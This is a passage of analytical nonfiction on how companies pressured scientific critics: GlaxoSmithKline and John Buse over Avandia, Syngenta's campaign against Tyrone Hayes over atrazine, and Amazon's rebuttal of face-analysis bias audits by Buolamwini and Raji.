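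To prepare for his talk, Buse went through the published papers and the slides from the FDA's hearings. In written testimony to Congress, Buse (2007) recalled that Avandia seemed to raise LDL cholesterol. Higher LDL usually means more heart attacks, so he looked for them in the trials. Patients on Avandia had more serious cardiovascular events and more cardiovascular deaths than patients on other diabetes drugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. He showed his slides to SmithKline Beecham's scientists before the talk and found their comments helpful.

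One talk caused most of the trouble. In a letter to the company soon afterwards, Buse said that he had spent one minute of 25 on the heart and had told the audience that the effect was nowhere near significant. He regretted saying, to save time, that events were up 50% without giving the actual numbers. A percentage alone doesn't show how little evidence there may be. For example, six heart attacks in one group and four in another of equal size is a 50% increase, but differences like that often occur by chance.

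Lilly had sponsored the session, and Takeda had paid Buse speaking fees, although he had also worked as a consultant and trial investigator for SmithKline Beecham. The company therefore had a reasonable rebuttal and could fairly ask about his financial ties.

### "Avandia Renegade"

The Senate Finance Committee staff report *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2007) quotes the company's emails. On 25 June 1999, executives discussed Buse under the title "Avandia Renegade". The writer of one email said Buse had "repeatedly and intentionally misrepresented" the data, and proposed a firm warning letter. If he did it again, the "punishment" would be complaints to his academic superiors and to the bodies that accredited his teaching of other doctors. The writer added that the company did too little work at the university to make threats there.

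Tachi Yamada, the head of research, replied that the company could sue Buse "for knowingly defaming our product" or launch "a well planned offensive on behalf of Avandia". He copied in the chief executive, Jean-Pierre Garnier, and wrote that the two had discussed Buse. He then phoned Fred Sparling, the head of Buse's department and an old professional acquaintance. Merck's Louis Sherwood made a similar call to Stanford sixteen months later.

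Buse described the calls to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2007. He said Sparling had told him that someone at the company considered him a liar and "for sale". Another SmithKline Beecham employee had told him that the company's market value had fallen by about $4 billion and that some people there thought he might be liable for it. The figure comes from Buse's memory eight years later. He said he had never checked whether the shares had fallen, and the Senate staff quote no document that mentions the sum. The legal threat is better documented. Buse's 1999 letter complains of "implied threats of lawsuits", and Yamada's email proposed suing him.

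In the letter, Buse told Yamada that he couldn't change his opinions without new data, and asked him to "call off the dogs". But he had already signed the company's draft of a statement without changing a word. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *GlaxoSmithKline Tried to Silence the Scientist Who Exposed the Dangers* (2017), an advocacy group's account, quotes parts of the statement, which said that his comments "had been taken out of context" and that only years of use and comparative trials would put any drug into perspective. Company staff called it a "clarification letter" in one email and a retraction in others. By 2 July, about a week after the affair began, an employee was reporting that a financial firm would delete a question mark it had put under Avandia's cardiovascular events, along with a table from Buse's talk.

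### The company's reply

On 21 May 2007 GlaxoSmithKline said that any suggestion it had tried to silence independent investigation of data was "absolutely false", according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Senators ask for details of effort to muzzle a doctor's concern* (2007). Two weeks later Moncef Slaoui, who had succeeded Yamada, told the House committee that Buse had made a mistake in an otherwise good and balanced presentation, and that the company had been right to ask him to correct it. Slaoui called what followed a "hefty debate" between passionate scientists, but said that he would probably have handled it differently and that the company regretted that Buse "felt pressured".

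According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), Yamada told Senate staff that he had called to find out whether Buse's statements were legitimate or a rival was paying him. Checking for payments from a rival was reasonable, but his explanation would be convincing only if the quoted emails were about payments rather than lawsuits, punishment and an offensive. The company could also have asked Buse, who had told the FDA that February that he consulted for both sides.

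Slaoui's defence covers only the request for a correction, and the 50% figure did need correcting. But SmithKline Beecham could have published the numbers or asked for time at the next meeting, and doctors would have learned how limited the evidence was. A private statement for investors did not give Buse's audience that information.

In 2007, Buse told the House committee that the ugliest parts of the episode came from the anger of a few people who felt they had presented their data honestly, and that he had had no trouble since. Two years earlier, in a private email to the cardiologist Steven Nissen, he wrote that the company "certainly intimidated" him and that he was embarrassed to have "caved in".

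### The evidence, 2007 to 2020

Nissen, of the Cleveland Clinic, did the analysis that made Avandia notorious. He had asked GlaxoSmithKline for data on individual patients, but the company would provide them only if one of its own statisticians analyzed them. He refused, and he and Kathy Wolski instead did a meta-analysis of summary results from 42 trials. They compared patients on Avandia with the other patients within each trial and then combined the comparisons.

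Nissen and Wolski published their analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 21 May 2007. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on Avandia as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. Because heart attacks were rare, this means the risk was about 43% higher, though the data were consistent with an increase of anywhere from 3% to 98%. The estimate was based on only 158 heart attacks among more than 25,000 patients. For death from cardiovascular causes, the odds ratio was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74, which just includes 1, or no effect. FDAnews (2007), a trade newsletter, reported both increases without the intervals.

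GlaxoSmithKline had seen the paper early because Steve Haffner, one of the journal's reviewers and a consultant to the company, had faxed it a copy. According to the 2010 Senate Finance Committee report, the company's statistician found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". On 8 May Slaoui wrote to colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and the company had all reached comparable figures, between 30% and 43%. The company then attacked the paper in public, arguing mainly that a meta-analysis of trials not designed to study the heart can only suggest a hypothesis. Buse said the same about both his own work and Nissen's. But the company should also have mentioned that its own meta-analysis agreed with the one it was criticising. It had posted its analysis online and given it to the FDA in 2006, but doctors who heard only the criticism would not have known that the two agreed.

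An FDA advisory panel considered all this in July 2007 and voted 20 to 3 that Avandia raised the risk of heart trouble, but 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. GlaxoSmithKline (2010) quoted only the second vote when it answered the Senate. The company's reply relied mainly on RECORD, a trial of about 4,400 patients that started in 2001. RECORD compared Avandia plus one of the two standard diabetes drugs with the two standard drugs together. Over an average of five and a half years, the two groups had almost the same rate of cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays.

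RECORD was too small to settle whether rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% increase in risk, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly 460 heart attacks. RECORD had about 120. The Senate staff found that GlaxoSmithKline had known since at least 2004 that the trial was too small to give a reliable answer on cardiovascular safety. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking which drug, and this could have affected the events they reported.

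In July 2010, 20 of the 33 members of a second FDA panel voted to keep the drug on the market, most of them with stronger warnings or restrictions, and 12 voted to withdraw it. Pharmafile's *Avandia letter misleading, FDA tells Glaxo* (2010) correctly reports that the panel recommended keeping Avandia on the market, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that it recommended a recall. On 23 September the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the drug's licence. The same day the FDA limited it to patients already taking it and those for whom other drugs, including Actos, were unsuitable, and ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD.

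GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in July 2012 to three criminal charges as part of a $3 billion settlement. Two concerned the marketing of the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin. The third was for failing to report certain Avandia safety data to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, including data from two studies the company had carried out because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. This is hard to reconcile with the company's 2010 statement that it had reported its results to regulators "in a timely fashion". The plea was not an admission that Avandia caused heart attacks, and it covered nothing the company did to Buse. The company also settled, without admitting liability, civil allegations that it had misled doctors about the drug's safety.

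Researchers at Duke University reviewed RECORD's patient files and reassessed the deaths, strokes and heart attacks. Their results were close to the original ones. The combined risk of the three was 0.95 times as high on Avandia as on standard diabetes drugs, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.17. In November 2013 the FDA announced that the trial showed no higher risk of heart attack than with those drugs. It then began to lift its restrictions on Avandia and removed the last of them in 2015. The drug remains off the market in Europe.

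The Duke review answered the charge of miscounting, but it couldn't add patients. Its estimate for heart attacks alone was 1.13, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.59, which still includes Nissen's 1.43. In 2010 Nissen and Wolski had added RECORD and other new trials to their analysis, and its ratio fell to 1.28, while the extra deaths almost disappeared. Joshua Wallach and colleagues, in the *BMJ* in 2020, used individual patient data for many of the trials and found a clear increase in heart failure, a known effect of this family of drugs, and a small, uncertain increase in heart attacks.

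Buse was right that the question needed study, but later evidence has not supported his 50% figure, and the extra deaths he noticed were probably due to chance. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in 2017 that Nissen's analysis had confirmed Buse's findings, but did not mention that the FDA had since lifted its restrictions on the drug.

### Did the pressure delay the studies?

Whether Buse was right about Avandia doesn't affect how acceptable the pressure on him was. Nobody knew in June 1999 whether the drug harmed the heart, and a threat to sue frightens a researcher equally whether he is right or wrong. Yamada also phoned the University of Pennsylvania that summer about two doctors who were about to publish a case of liver failure in a patient on Avandia. Both doctors now think the drug probably doesn't cause liver problems, but they told the Senate staff that the company's calls had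 a chilling effect on their work. They spoke anonymously because they still feared retaliation. Yamada denied intending to intimidate them. The doctors wanted to report the case so that others could look for similar ones and find out whether it was a coincidence.

The Senate staff made the stronger claim that some heart attacks might have been avoided if the company had taken Buse seriously. They cited an FDA estimate of 83,000 excess heart attacks, which assumes that the drug caused them. If the FDA's view since 2013 is correct, the true number could be close to zero. The documents only partly support the more modest claim that the pressure delayed trials that could have settled the matter.

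Buse was less silent than the Senate staff suggest. In March 2000 he wrote to the head of the FDA about the possible risk to the heart and asked for safety trials in high-risk patients. He also said in that letter that he spent about half his lecture time on how the company was marketing Avandia. In November 2000 an executive wrote that Buse had "stopped his out-right bashing", which suggests that he had not been silent for the previous sixteen months. By then the company was courting him. An email from early 2001 proposed supplying the company's interpretation of the cholesterol data for a textbook he was writing, in a form "that appears academic rather than too commercial". The friendlier approach may have quietened him as much as the threats had.

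Besides raising the problem in lectures, Buse wrote to both the company and the FDA. In his 1999 letter to Yamada, he said that trials comparing the glitazones directly "need to be done", and that others would do them if SmithKline Beecham didn't. He could not remember any specific reply from the FDA. The company started a large trial called ADOPT in 2000 and RECORD in 2001, but ADOPT's designers did not plan to check heart attacks carefully. At that time, the FDA could request a trial after approval but not require one. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist, told the House committee that he didn't know whether the FDA had failed to ask for the right study or the company hadn't wanted to do it.

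The events of 2007 are the best argument that public criticism would have made a difference. After Nissen's paper, the FDA directed GlaxoSmithKline to run TIDE, a trial of 16,000 patients that would compare Avandia with both Actos and a placebo. Buse had asked for a similar trial in 1999, when it would have been fairly easy to justify. By 2010 suspicion of the drug had grown so strong that a Senate report questioned whether continuing TIDE was ethical, according to NEJM's *Senators and FDA Officials Attack Avandia* (2010). David Graham, an FDA medical officer, pleaded with the agency to stop the trial, and the FDA halted it that year with only a small part of its patients enrolled. Few doctors prescribe Avandia now, so nobody is likely to run a trial large enough to show whether it causes heart attacks.

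## Syngenta and Tyrone Hayes

Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that atrazine, a weedkiller that American farmers spray mostly on corn, disrupts the sexual development of frogs. Syngenta, the Swiss company that makes most atrazine, spent years trying to damage his reputation. Unlike John Buse, who signed the statement that SmithKline Beecham had drafted for him and was later embarrassed about it, Hayes fought back, sometimes with obscene rhymes. Syngenta's plans are documented in unusual detail, as is Hayes's behaviour, which made some of those plans much easier to carry out.

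### Male frogs that laid eggs

In 1997 Hayes took a contract from Novartis Agribusiness, one of the two businesses that formed Syngenta in 2000, to study atrazine's effects on amphibians. He was a young assistant professor and assumed the company would not have hired him if it expected bad news, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Syngenta Harassed the Scientist Who Exposed Risks of its Herbicide Atrazine* (2017). When his results suggested that the chemical interfered with male frogs, he says, Novartis refused to let him publish them. He left in 2000 and repeated the work with funding from Berkeley and the National Science Foundation.

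Hayes and his colleagues published the main results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2002. They had raised tadpoles of the African clawed frog in water containing 0.01 to 200 parts per billion (ppb) of atrazine until the tadpoles became frogs. At doses of 0.1 ppb and above, 16% to 20% had abnormal sex organs, and some had both testes and ovaries. From 1 ppb upwards, males also had an undersized larynx, the organ they use to make mating calls. The EPA allows up to 3 ppb in drinking water, 30 times the lowest dose that had an effect. Hayes suspected that atrazine switches on aromatase, an enzyme that turns testosterone into oestrogen.

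In 2010 Hayes reported a more startling result in the same journal. Male clawed frogs have two Z chromosomes, while females have a Z and a W. He raised 80 genetically male frogs for up to three years, 40 of them in water with 2.5 ppb of atrazine. Four of the exposed frogs grew into females, while all the unexposed frogs stayed male. Two of the four mated with ordinary males and produced viable eggs. The offspring were all male, as expected when neither parent has a W chromosome.

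Only four frogs turned female, all of them exposed to atrazine. If atrazine had no effect and four of the 80 frogs were going to turn female anyway, all four would be in the exposed group about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. But genetic males of this species rarely become female without chemical exposure, so chance is a less likely explanation than that calculation suggests. The exposed frogs that remained male also had lower testosterone and fewer sperm, and that finding doesn't depend on the four that turned female.

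### What Syngenta's staff wrote down

Syngenta's files became public through a lawsuit that the Holiday Shores Sanitary District in Illinois filed in 2004 to recover the cost of removing atrazine from its drinking water. The court unsealed some of the documents in 2011 and more after a request from the investigative news site 100Reporters, where Clare Howard described them. The public record is probably incomplete. According to SEJ's *Syngenta Claims Secrecy in Atrazine Trial* (2011), lawyers for the water utilities alleged that Syngenta had told employees to copy company lawyers into all correspondence on atrazine so that it could claim legal privilege.

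Sherry Ford, Syngenta's head of external communications, kept notes of the meetings about Hayes. Her team's first goal was to "discredit Hayes". Howard quotes her reasoning that "If TH is involved in scandal, the enviros will drop him", and that the company could stop people citing his data "by revealing him as non-credible".

In April 2005 Ford ranked possible tactics by how risky they were for the company. Some were legitimate, such as publishing an outside critique of his science. Others had nothing to do with science. This table compares the ideas with what is known to have happened:

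| Idea | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rebut him at every public appearance | A spokeswoman confirmed that a Syngenta representative tried to attend his talks |
| Publish a third-party critique | Ford testified that Syngenta had asked Alex Avery, of the Hudson Institute, to write reports critical of Hayes |
| Contact Berkeley | Syngenta complained to the university in 2009 and 2010 |
| Make his emails public | Syngenta released more than 100 pages of them in 2010 |
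| Investigate his wife | Ford admitted that the company had investigated Hayes; nothing public shows that it investigated his wife |
| Offer him "unlimited research funds" | A campaign group reported an offer of $2 million for private research; nobody has tied it to this note |
| Buy his name as an internet search term | Ads attacking him did appear, but who paid for them is unclear |

Advocacy groups have sometimes skipped the second column. Goldman (2013), in *Interference in the Science of Atrazine (Again)*, wrote that Syngenta "investigated his family", which goes beyond Ford's note about his wife. (Hayes does say that Syngenta employees told him to his face that they were going after his family.)

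Howard concluded that Syngenta had apparently decided against buying Hayes's name as a search advertising keyword. But Randy Krotz, an executive at the public relations firm v-Fluence, emailed a Syngenta manager on 26 February 2010 that his firm was "preparing" ads for people who searched for "Tyrone Hayes" or "atrazine frogs". One, headlined "Freaky Frog Science from Tyrone Hayes", would link to a Fox News piece. The email is in a court exhibit published as v-Fluence (2024). The Union of Concerned Scientists cites a 2012 magazine report that searches for Hayes's name brought up paid results from AgSense, an agribusiness coalition.

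Days before the 2010 frog paper came out, Krotz recommended a stream of press releases to "drown it out". Another ad was to link to a criticism of Hayes from October 2002, which couldn't rebut the new experiment because it was written years before the paper.

Syngenta also commissioned a psychological profile of Hayes. Ford's notes from a 2005 meeting describe him as "paranoid schizo and narcissistic". A diagnosis made at a distance by people the company was paying is almost no evidence about whether his findings on frogs' testes were correct, though questions about his honesty would be fair if he might have invented data.

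Syngenta also called a possible future employer of Hayes, much as Merck and SmithKline Beecham had phoned critics' superiors. Duke University, near the company's American headquarters, was considering Hayes for a job. Ford testified that a Syngenta employee, Gary Dickson, had contacted a dean there to tell him about the company's contentious relationship with Hayes. In a memo, Syngenta denied pressuring Duke. According to a consultant's document, the company wanted to protect its reputation in its own community. The call may not have affected Duke's decision, but Hayes did not know what Dickson had said and so could not respond to it.

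### The advisers, a reporter and a judge

The company looked into other scientists as well as Hayes. In her deposition, Ford read aloud a memo indicating that Syngenta had hired a detective agency to investigate members of an EPA scientific panel on atrazine. The memo's writer thought it unhelpful "if it were generally known that we research SAP [panel] members" and had held back "the real good stuff". Checking federal advisers for financial conflicts would be relevant scrutiny, but a company could do that openly. Goldman notes that it is unclear what Syngenta did with the agency's findings.

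This memo is hard to reconcile with other testimony by Ford. *Syngenta PR's Weed-Killer Spin Machine* (Hodai and Graves, 2012) reports that in June 2011 she swore that neither Syngenta nor anyone acting for it had "investigated" anybody except Hayes. No one defined the word at the deposition, and she may have meant it narrowly. The article also describes a March 2010 dossier on Danielle Ivory, a reporter who had been asking the company questions. The consultant who wrote it concluded that her "professional reputation and ego" were tied to the attack on atrazine. Ford's own notes from 2005 list the supposed weaknesses of a judge who might have heard the water case, including his use of dating websites.

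When Howard asked about the psychological profile of Hayes, Syngenta replied that it had "focused on the science and the facts", and that no one could be exposed to enough atrazine in water to affect their health. The first claim is hard to reconcile with commissioning the profile. The company did not respond to her questions about the detective agency or the judge. It has also said that it never carried out many of the ideas in the notes, which appears to be true of some of them.

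### Paid to sound independent

In July 2002 Jay Byrne, a Syngenta consultant and the president of v-Fluence, warned Ford's office about a forthcoming study by Joseph Kiesecker of Penn State that linked pesticides and parasites to deformed frogs. Byrne thought direct comments from Syngenta would only give "MORE credibility to the author and his claims". He recommended that outside groups respond quickly, using information from Syngenta.

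Later that year v-Fluence proposed training sessions in Washington for "supportive third parties to act as spokespeople on Hayes and other atrazine-related issues". It also suggested $1,500 in honoraria for two allies whose names would appear on an opinion column. An undated list of attendees at v-Fluence media training includes Avery and Steven Milloy, the columnist who attacked Needleman.

By the end of the decade the company had a "Supportive Third Party Stakeholders Database" of 130 people and organisations. Syngenta paid some of them, but being on the list doesn't prove that a person took money. In some cases the company or its public relations firms wrote an article and then searched the database for someone to sign it. Jayne Thompson, a consultant in Chicago, praised a 2006 essay by Jay Lehr of the Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank, because he "comes off sounding like an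 unbiased expert".

The Center for Media and Democracy's *Syngenta's Paid Third Party Pundits Spin the "News" on Atrazine* lists some of Syngenta's payments. Richard Fawcett, a consultant who dismissed Hayes's findings in a webcast, received at least $500,000 between 1995 and 2011. The Hudson Institute received at least $68,550. Don Coursey, an economist at the University of Chicago, earned $35,000 for one report on the cost of banning atrazine. The report stated that Coursey had prepared it for Syngenta, but later press coverage and videos left that out. According to Howard, Syngenta supplied the data and edited his work.

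Milloy is the best example of a commentator who served several industries. He ran the website JunkScience.com and appeared on Fox News, which said it had not known that he took money from Philip Morris. The Center for Media and Democracy says he received more than $180,000 from the tobacco industry and reportedly took money from the oil company ExxonMobil as well. In December 2004 he asked Syngenta for $15,000 for a non-profit group. On 6 August 2008 he asked for $25,000 for another, telling the company to "send the check to me as usual". That afternoon he wrote to Ford that he had heard she had some talking points for him and "Would love to see them" (Ford and Milloy, *Atrazine talking points*, 2008). She replied the next morning that she could send something later that day.

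In a blog post called "Freaky-Frog Fraud", Milloy said that nobody could be sure Hayes's tanks contained 0.1 ppb of atrazine. The question was relevant, because the claim about very low doses would fail if the tanks held 50 times as much. But Milloy offered no measurements, and he did not tell readers that Syngenta, the manufacturer, was paying him. He may well have believed what he wrote. He had been attacking environmental and health research for years, and Syngenta presumably sought him out because he already agreed with it. Readers would still have checked his claims more carefully if they had known about the payments.

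The American Council on Science and Health, a group that opposes what it sees as excessive regulation, defended not disclosing its funding from Syngenta. Gilbert Ross, a doctor there, argued that disclosure would give "the mistaken impression that the donations came first". The council's opinions may have come first, but it had asked Syngenta for another $100,000 while the company was fighting bad press over atrazine, and Howard reports that Syngenta paid. Readers can't weigh Ross's explanation unless they know about the donations.

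### What counts against Hayes

Hayes sent Syngenta employees emails containing profanity and sexual taunts, some based on rap lyrics. According to Dalton's *E-mails on health effects of herbicide draw on rapper's lexicon*, the company complained to Berkeley in February 2009, and the university replied in a letter that Hayes had agreed to stop using offensive language. Hayes said he didn't know about the letter. He began sending offensive emails again in 2010, after a confrontation with a Syngenta scientist before a hearing of Illinois legislators. A legislator who was there confirmed that the two men argued but did not know what they said. The scientist denied provoking Hayes.

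Syngenta filed an ethics complaint on 19 July 2010 and published Hayes's emails. Berkeley's chief counsel found that Hayes had not broken its ethics rules, but the recipients still had a reasonable grievance. Hayes explained that he had grown up in a tough community in South Carolina, where "people did a lot more".

Discover's *From the annals of the science wars* argues that Hayes's lewd replies made him seem unhinged and spurred Syngenta on. The order of events only partly supports this, since Ford had written down "making emails public" and "contact Berkeley" five years earlier. She also noted that a consultant had taped a phone call with Hayes and "set him up". Syngenta was waiting for him to misbehave, though he could have chosen not to.

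The emails fail the three-question test at once, because writing obscene verse doesn't make a biologist's frog data less reliable. The complaints about his data have some basis. The American Council on Science and Health says that the EPA has never used any of Hayes's papers because he won't let the agency see his data. The council's funding is a reason to check this claim rather than ignore it. Anne Lindsay, an EPA official, told Minnesota legislators in 2005 that the agency had not seen raw data from Hayes's additional experiments. The claim that the EPA has never used his papers is weaker, since the agency's 2016 assessment of atrazine cites several of them, though citing a paper is not the same as relying on it. Hayes had as much reason as Needleman to distrust the people who wanted his files, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict a product needs to see the data.

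Scientists working for Syngenta also looked for the effects Hayes had reported and did not find them. Werner Kloas, an endocrinologist in Berlin, led the most important study. In two laboratories, his team exposed clawed frog tadpoles to between 0.01 and 100 ppb of atrazine and found no effect on their sex organs. Tadpoles given oestrogen for comparison did become more female, so the experiment could detect feminisation. The EPA had required the work, and American pesticide makers normally pay for the tests that regulators demand, but Avery misled people by citing Kloas among "independent researchers, who don't work for chemical companies". The EPA relied heavily on this study when it concluded in 2007 that atrazine does not harm the development of amphibians' sex organs.

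Hayes replied in 2004 to earlier company-funded work. He blamed its results on poor animal care and contaminated comparison sites, and argued that some of the data agreed with his. His reply doesn't refute Kloas's later work, which the EPA supervised.

### How the frogs and the weedkiller have fared

Researchers other than Hayes have since found that atrazine affects amphibians. Jason Rohr and Krista McCoy reviewed the literature in *Environmental Health Perspectives* in 2010 and counted changes in the structure of sex organs in 7 of 10 studies of fish and amphibians, and changes in sex hormones in 6 of 7. This is good evidence for Hayes's general claim that atrazine can disturb reproduction in these animals. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any particular dose, because the tally gives large and small experiments equal weight and includes some of Hayes's own studies.

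His more specific claims are less well supported. Kloas's results contradict the finding that 0.1 ppb of atrazine produces frogs with both testes and ovaries, at least in the clawed frogs he tested. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2010 experiment. Kloas ended his experiment when the tadpoles became frogs, while Hayes kept his in atrazine for years afterwards, so neither study can confirm or refute the other. For now, the claim that males can turn into fertile females at 2.5 ppb depends on four frogs.

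Hayes has also co-written work that names atrazine as a possible cause of reproductive cancers in people. Evidence linking atrazine to cancer has grown. An EPA panel found "suggestive evidence" of a link to some cancers in 2011, and IBTimes UK's *Endangered Species at Risk as Trump Administration Approves Continued Use* reports that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified atrazine as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2025. The agency judges whether a substance can cause cancer, not how many cases it causes at the levels people drink, so its classification doesn't refute Syngenta's claim about exposure or confirm a link to the particular cancers Hayes named.

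Hayes has made accusations about his treatment that nobody has properly tested. He told Howard that his laboratory fees were up to 20 times those of other researchers, and that funders were rejecting his grant applications despite top scores. He suspects Syngenta, but none of the files that Howard describes links the company to either problem. Brian Martin's double standard test would be easy to apply to the fees, by comparing what Berkeley charged Hayes with what it charged other laboratories that keep as many animals.

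The European Union withdrew approval of atrazine in 2004 because it was getting into groundwater, a decision that did not depend on Hayes's frog research. The American settlement did not depend on it either. Syngenta settled the water cases in 2012 for $105 million, without admitting fault, and the money went towards filtration for more than 1,000 water systems in six states.

Atrazine remains legal in the United States. In 2016 the EPA estimated that exposures exceeded its level of concern for long-term harm by up to 22 times for birds, 62 times for fish and 198 times for mammals. In 2021 it found that the chemical was likely to harm more than 1,000 protected species. Zenderoudi reports in *Federal review on weedkiller sparks backlash from environment and health groups* that the US Fish and Wildlife Service decided in April 2026 that atrazine did not threaten any of those species with extinction,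 provided that farmers followed certain restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a chemical can harm a species without wiping it out, but campaigners treated the 2026 decision as a reversal.

The EPA still has to finish its own review of atrazine, although some headlines announced that the government had approved its continued use. A spokesperson said that the agency would judge the risks to human health separately. *Newly Published Study* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, reports that the EPA's plan to cut pollution would bring only 1% of more than 11,000 contaminated watersheds down to levels the agency considers safe for aquatic life. On 14 October 2026 the group and its allies sued the agency for failing to complete the water quality standards for atrazine that it had begun work on in 1999, according to the group's *Lawsuit Challenges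 Trump EPA’s Failure to Cut Pesticide Pollution in Waterways* (2026).

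## Amazon, Google and researchers who reported faults in AI systems, 2019 to 2021

Syngenta's notes about Tyrone Hayes became public because an Illinois water district sued the company. Nobody has published comparable files about the researchers who reported faults in Amazon's and Google's AI systems between 2019 and 2021, so the record consists mostly of what each side wrote or told reporters.

### The face-analysis audit

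Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that some software could not detect dark-skinned faces like hers. In 2018 she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of how often three companies' services misjudged a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries and grouped the faces by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

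Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto. They added a small company, Kairos, and Amazon, which sold its Rekognition service to police forces. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported large improvements at the three original companies but not at the newcomers:

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
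|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% | 0% |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% | 0% |

Amazon's service misclassified 85 of 271 darker-skinned women and none of the 385 lighter-skinned men, a gap far too large to be chance. The comparison with Microsoft, IBM and Face++ was a little hard on Amazon, because Buolamwini and Gebru had sent those companies their original results in December 2017, giving them eight months to improve. Buolamwini herself said that Amazon "was where their competitors were a year ago", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019).

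### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, replied the day after the paper appeared. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he said the auditors had tested the wrong function. They had tested Rekognition's facial analysis, which describes a face, for example as male or smiling. Police want its facial recognition, which compares a face with stored photographs to find a match.

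Wood's rebuttal had merit, because the audit did not measure false matches. But Raji and Buolamwini had reported errors in guessing sex, and those errors were real regardless of how well the matching function worked. Buolamwini replied that police can use sex to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Later in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 face-recognition programs. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. These results support the general worry that matching has the same problem, but they don't measure Rekognition's performance.

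Wood also complained that the paper did not give its confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and users can ignore answers below a chosen score. The auditors had counted whichever label scored higher, without requiring a minimum score. This objection was also reasonable, because thresholds can greatly change results. When IBM tested its own updated service on similar portraits and counted only answers with more than 99% confidence, it reported errors on 3.46% of darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 16.97%.

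A high threshold can also hide failures. If a service gives no answer for 100 of the 271 darker-skinned women because its confidence is below the threshold, its error rate on the other 171 may be very low, even though more than a third of the women got no result. An audit that reported errors and missing answers at several thresholds would have been a better response to Wood than the published one.

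Amazon's earlier advice weakened its case for the 99% threshold that Wood recommended for police. After an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union, the company had told police customers to use "at least 95%", according to Gizmodo. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, found that Amazon had also privately encouraged police to use lower thresholds for investigations. POGO's *About-Face* describes how the company's advice changed. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's few publicly known police customers, told Gizmodo that it used no threshold at all. It later added that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

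Wood was right that the auditors had used an old version of Rekognition, which Amazon had updated that November. He said that AWS had tested the new version on more than 12,000 faces, 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. That test was much larger than the audit, and if the results were as he described, they would be good evidence that Amazon had fixed the problem. But AWS published neither the photographs nor the error rates, and it sorted people by ethnicity rather than skin tone, which varies a great deal within an ethnic group. Wood also reported no false matches at the 99% threshold against a million images, but he did not say how many true matches the service missed.

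Two of Amazon's charges concerned the researchers' conduct. Wood said that they had not taken up his offers to collaborate. Michael Punke, the head of public policy at AWS, wrote in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* that outside testers had "refused to make their training data and testing parameters publicly available". It was fair to raise this, just as it was fair to ask Herbert Needleman for his data, but Punke seems to have been wrong about this audit. Researchers could get the portraits under licence, and IBM and Microsoft, which could not agree to the licence, had followed the paper's instructions and produced comparable results, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

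Wood came closest to a personal attack when he accused the researchers of using unsuitable tests "to amplify the test's false and misleading conclusions through the news media". Even if true, this charge about their motives would not make the error rates less likely to be right. Neither he nor Punke named Buolamwini or Raji, but Buolamwini said she had not expected the reaction to be "quite so hostile".

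### The open letter and the police pause

In spring 2019, 26 AI scientists published a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. More than 70 eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. The signatories accused Wood of "discrediting peer reviewed research" and argued that bias in one function was a reason to worry about the other. Some of them worked for Amazon's competitors Google and Microsoft. That is a reason to give the letter slightly less weight, but its technical arguments don't depend on who made them.

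Wood tried to lower confidence in a paper, and some of his arguments were poor. But he signed them, stated his interest and argued mainly about method, so on the public evidence this was a scientific dispute that Amazon conducted rudely. Evidence that Amazon had paid supposedly independent critics or called the researchers' universities would change that judgment, but none has surfaced.

Later results suggest that Amazon improved the function it had defended. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru and colleagues tested several companies' services on guessing sex and on other tasks, such as guessing age. Amazon's and Microsoft's gaps between groups were smallest in guessing sex, the task on which both had been publicly audited, so companies may fix only what outsiders have measured.

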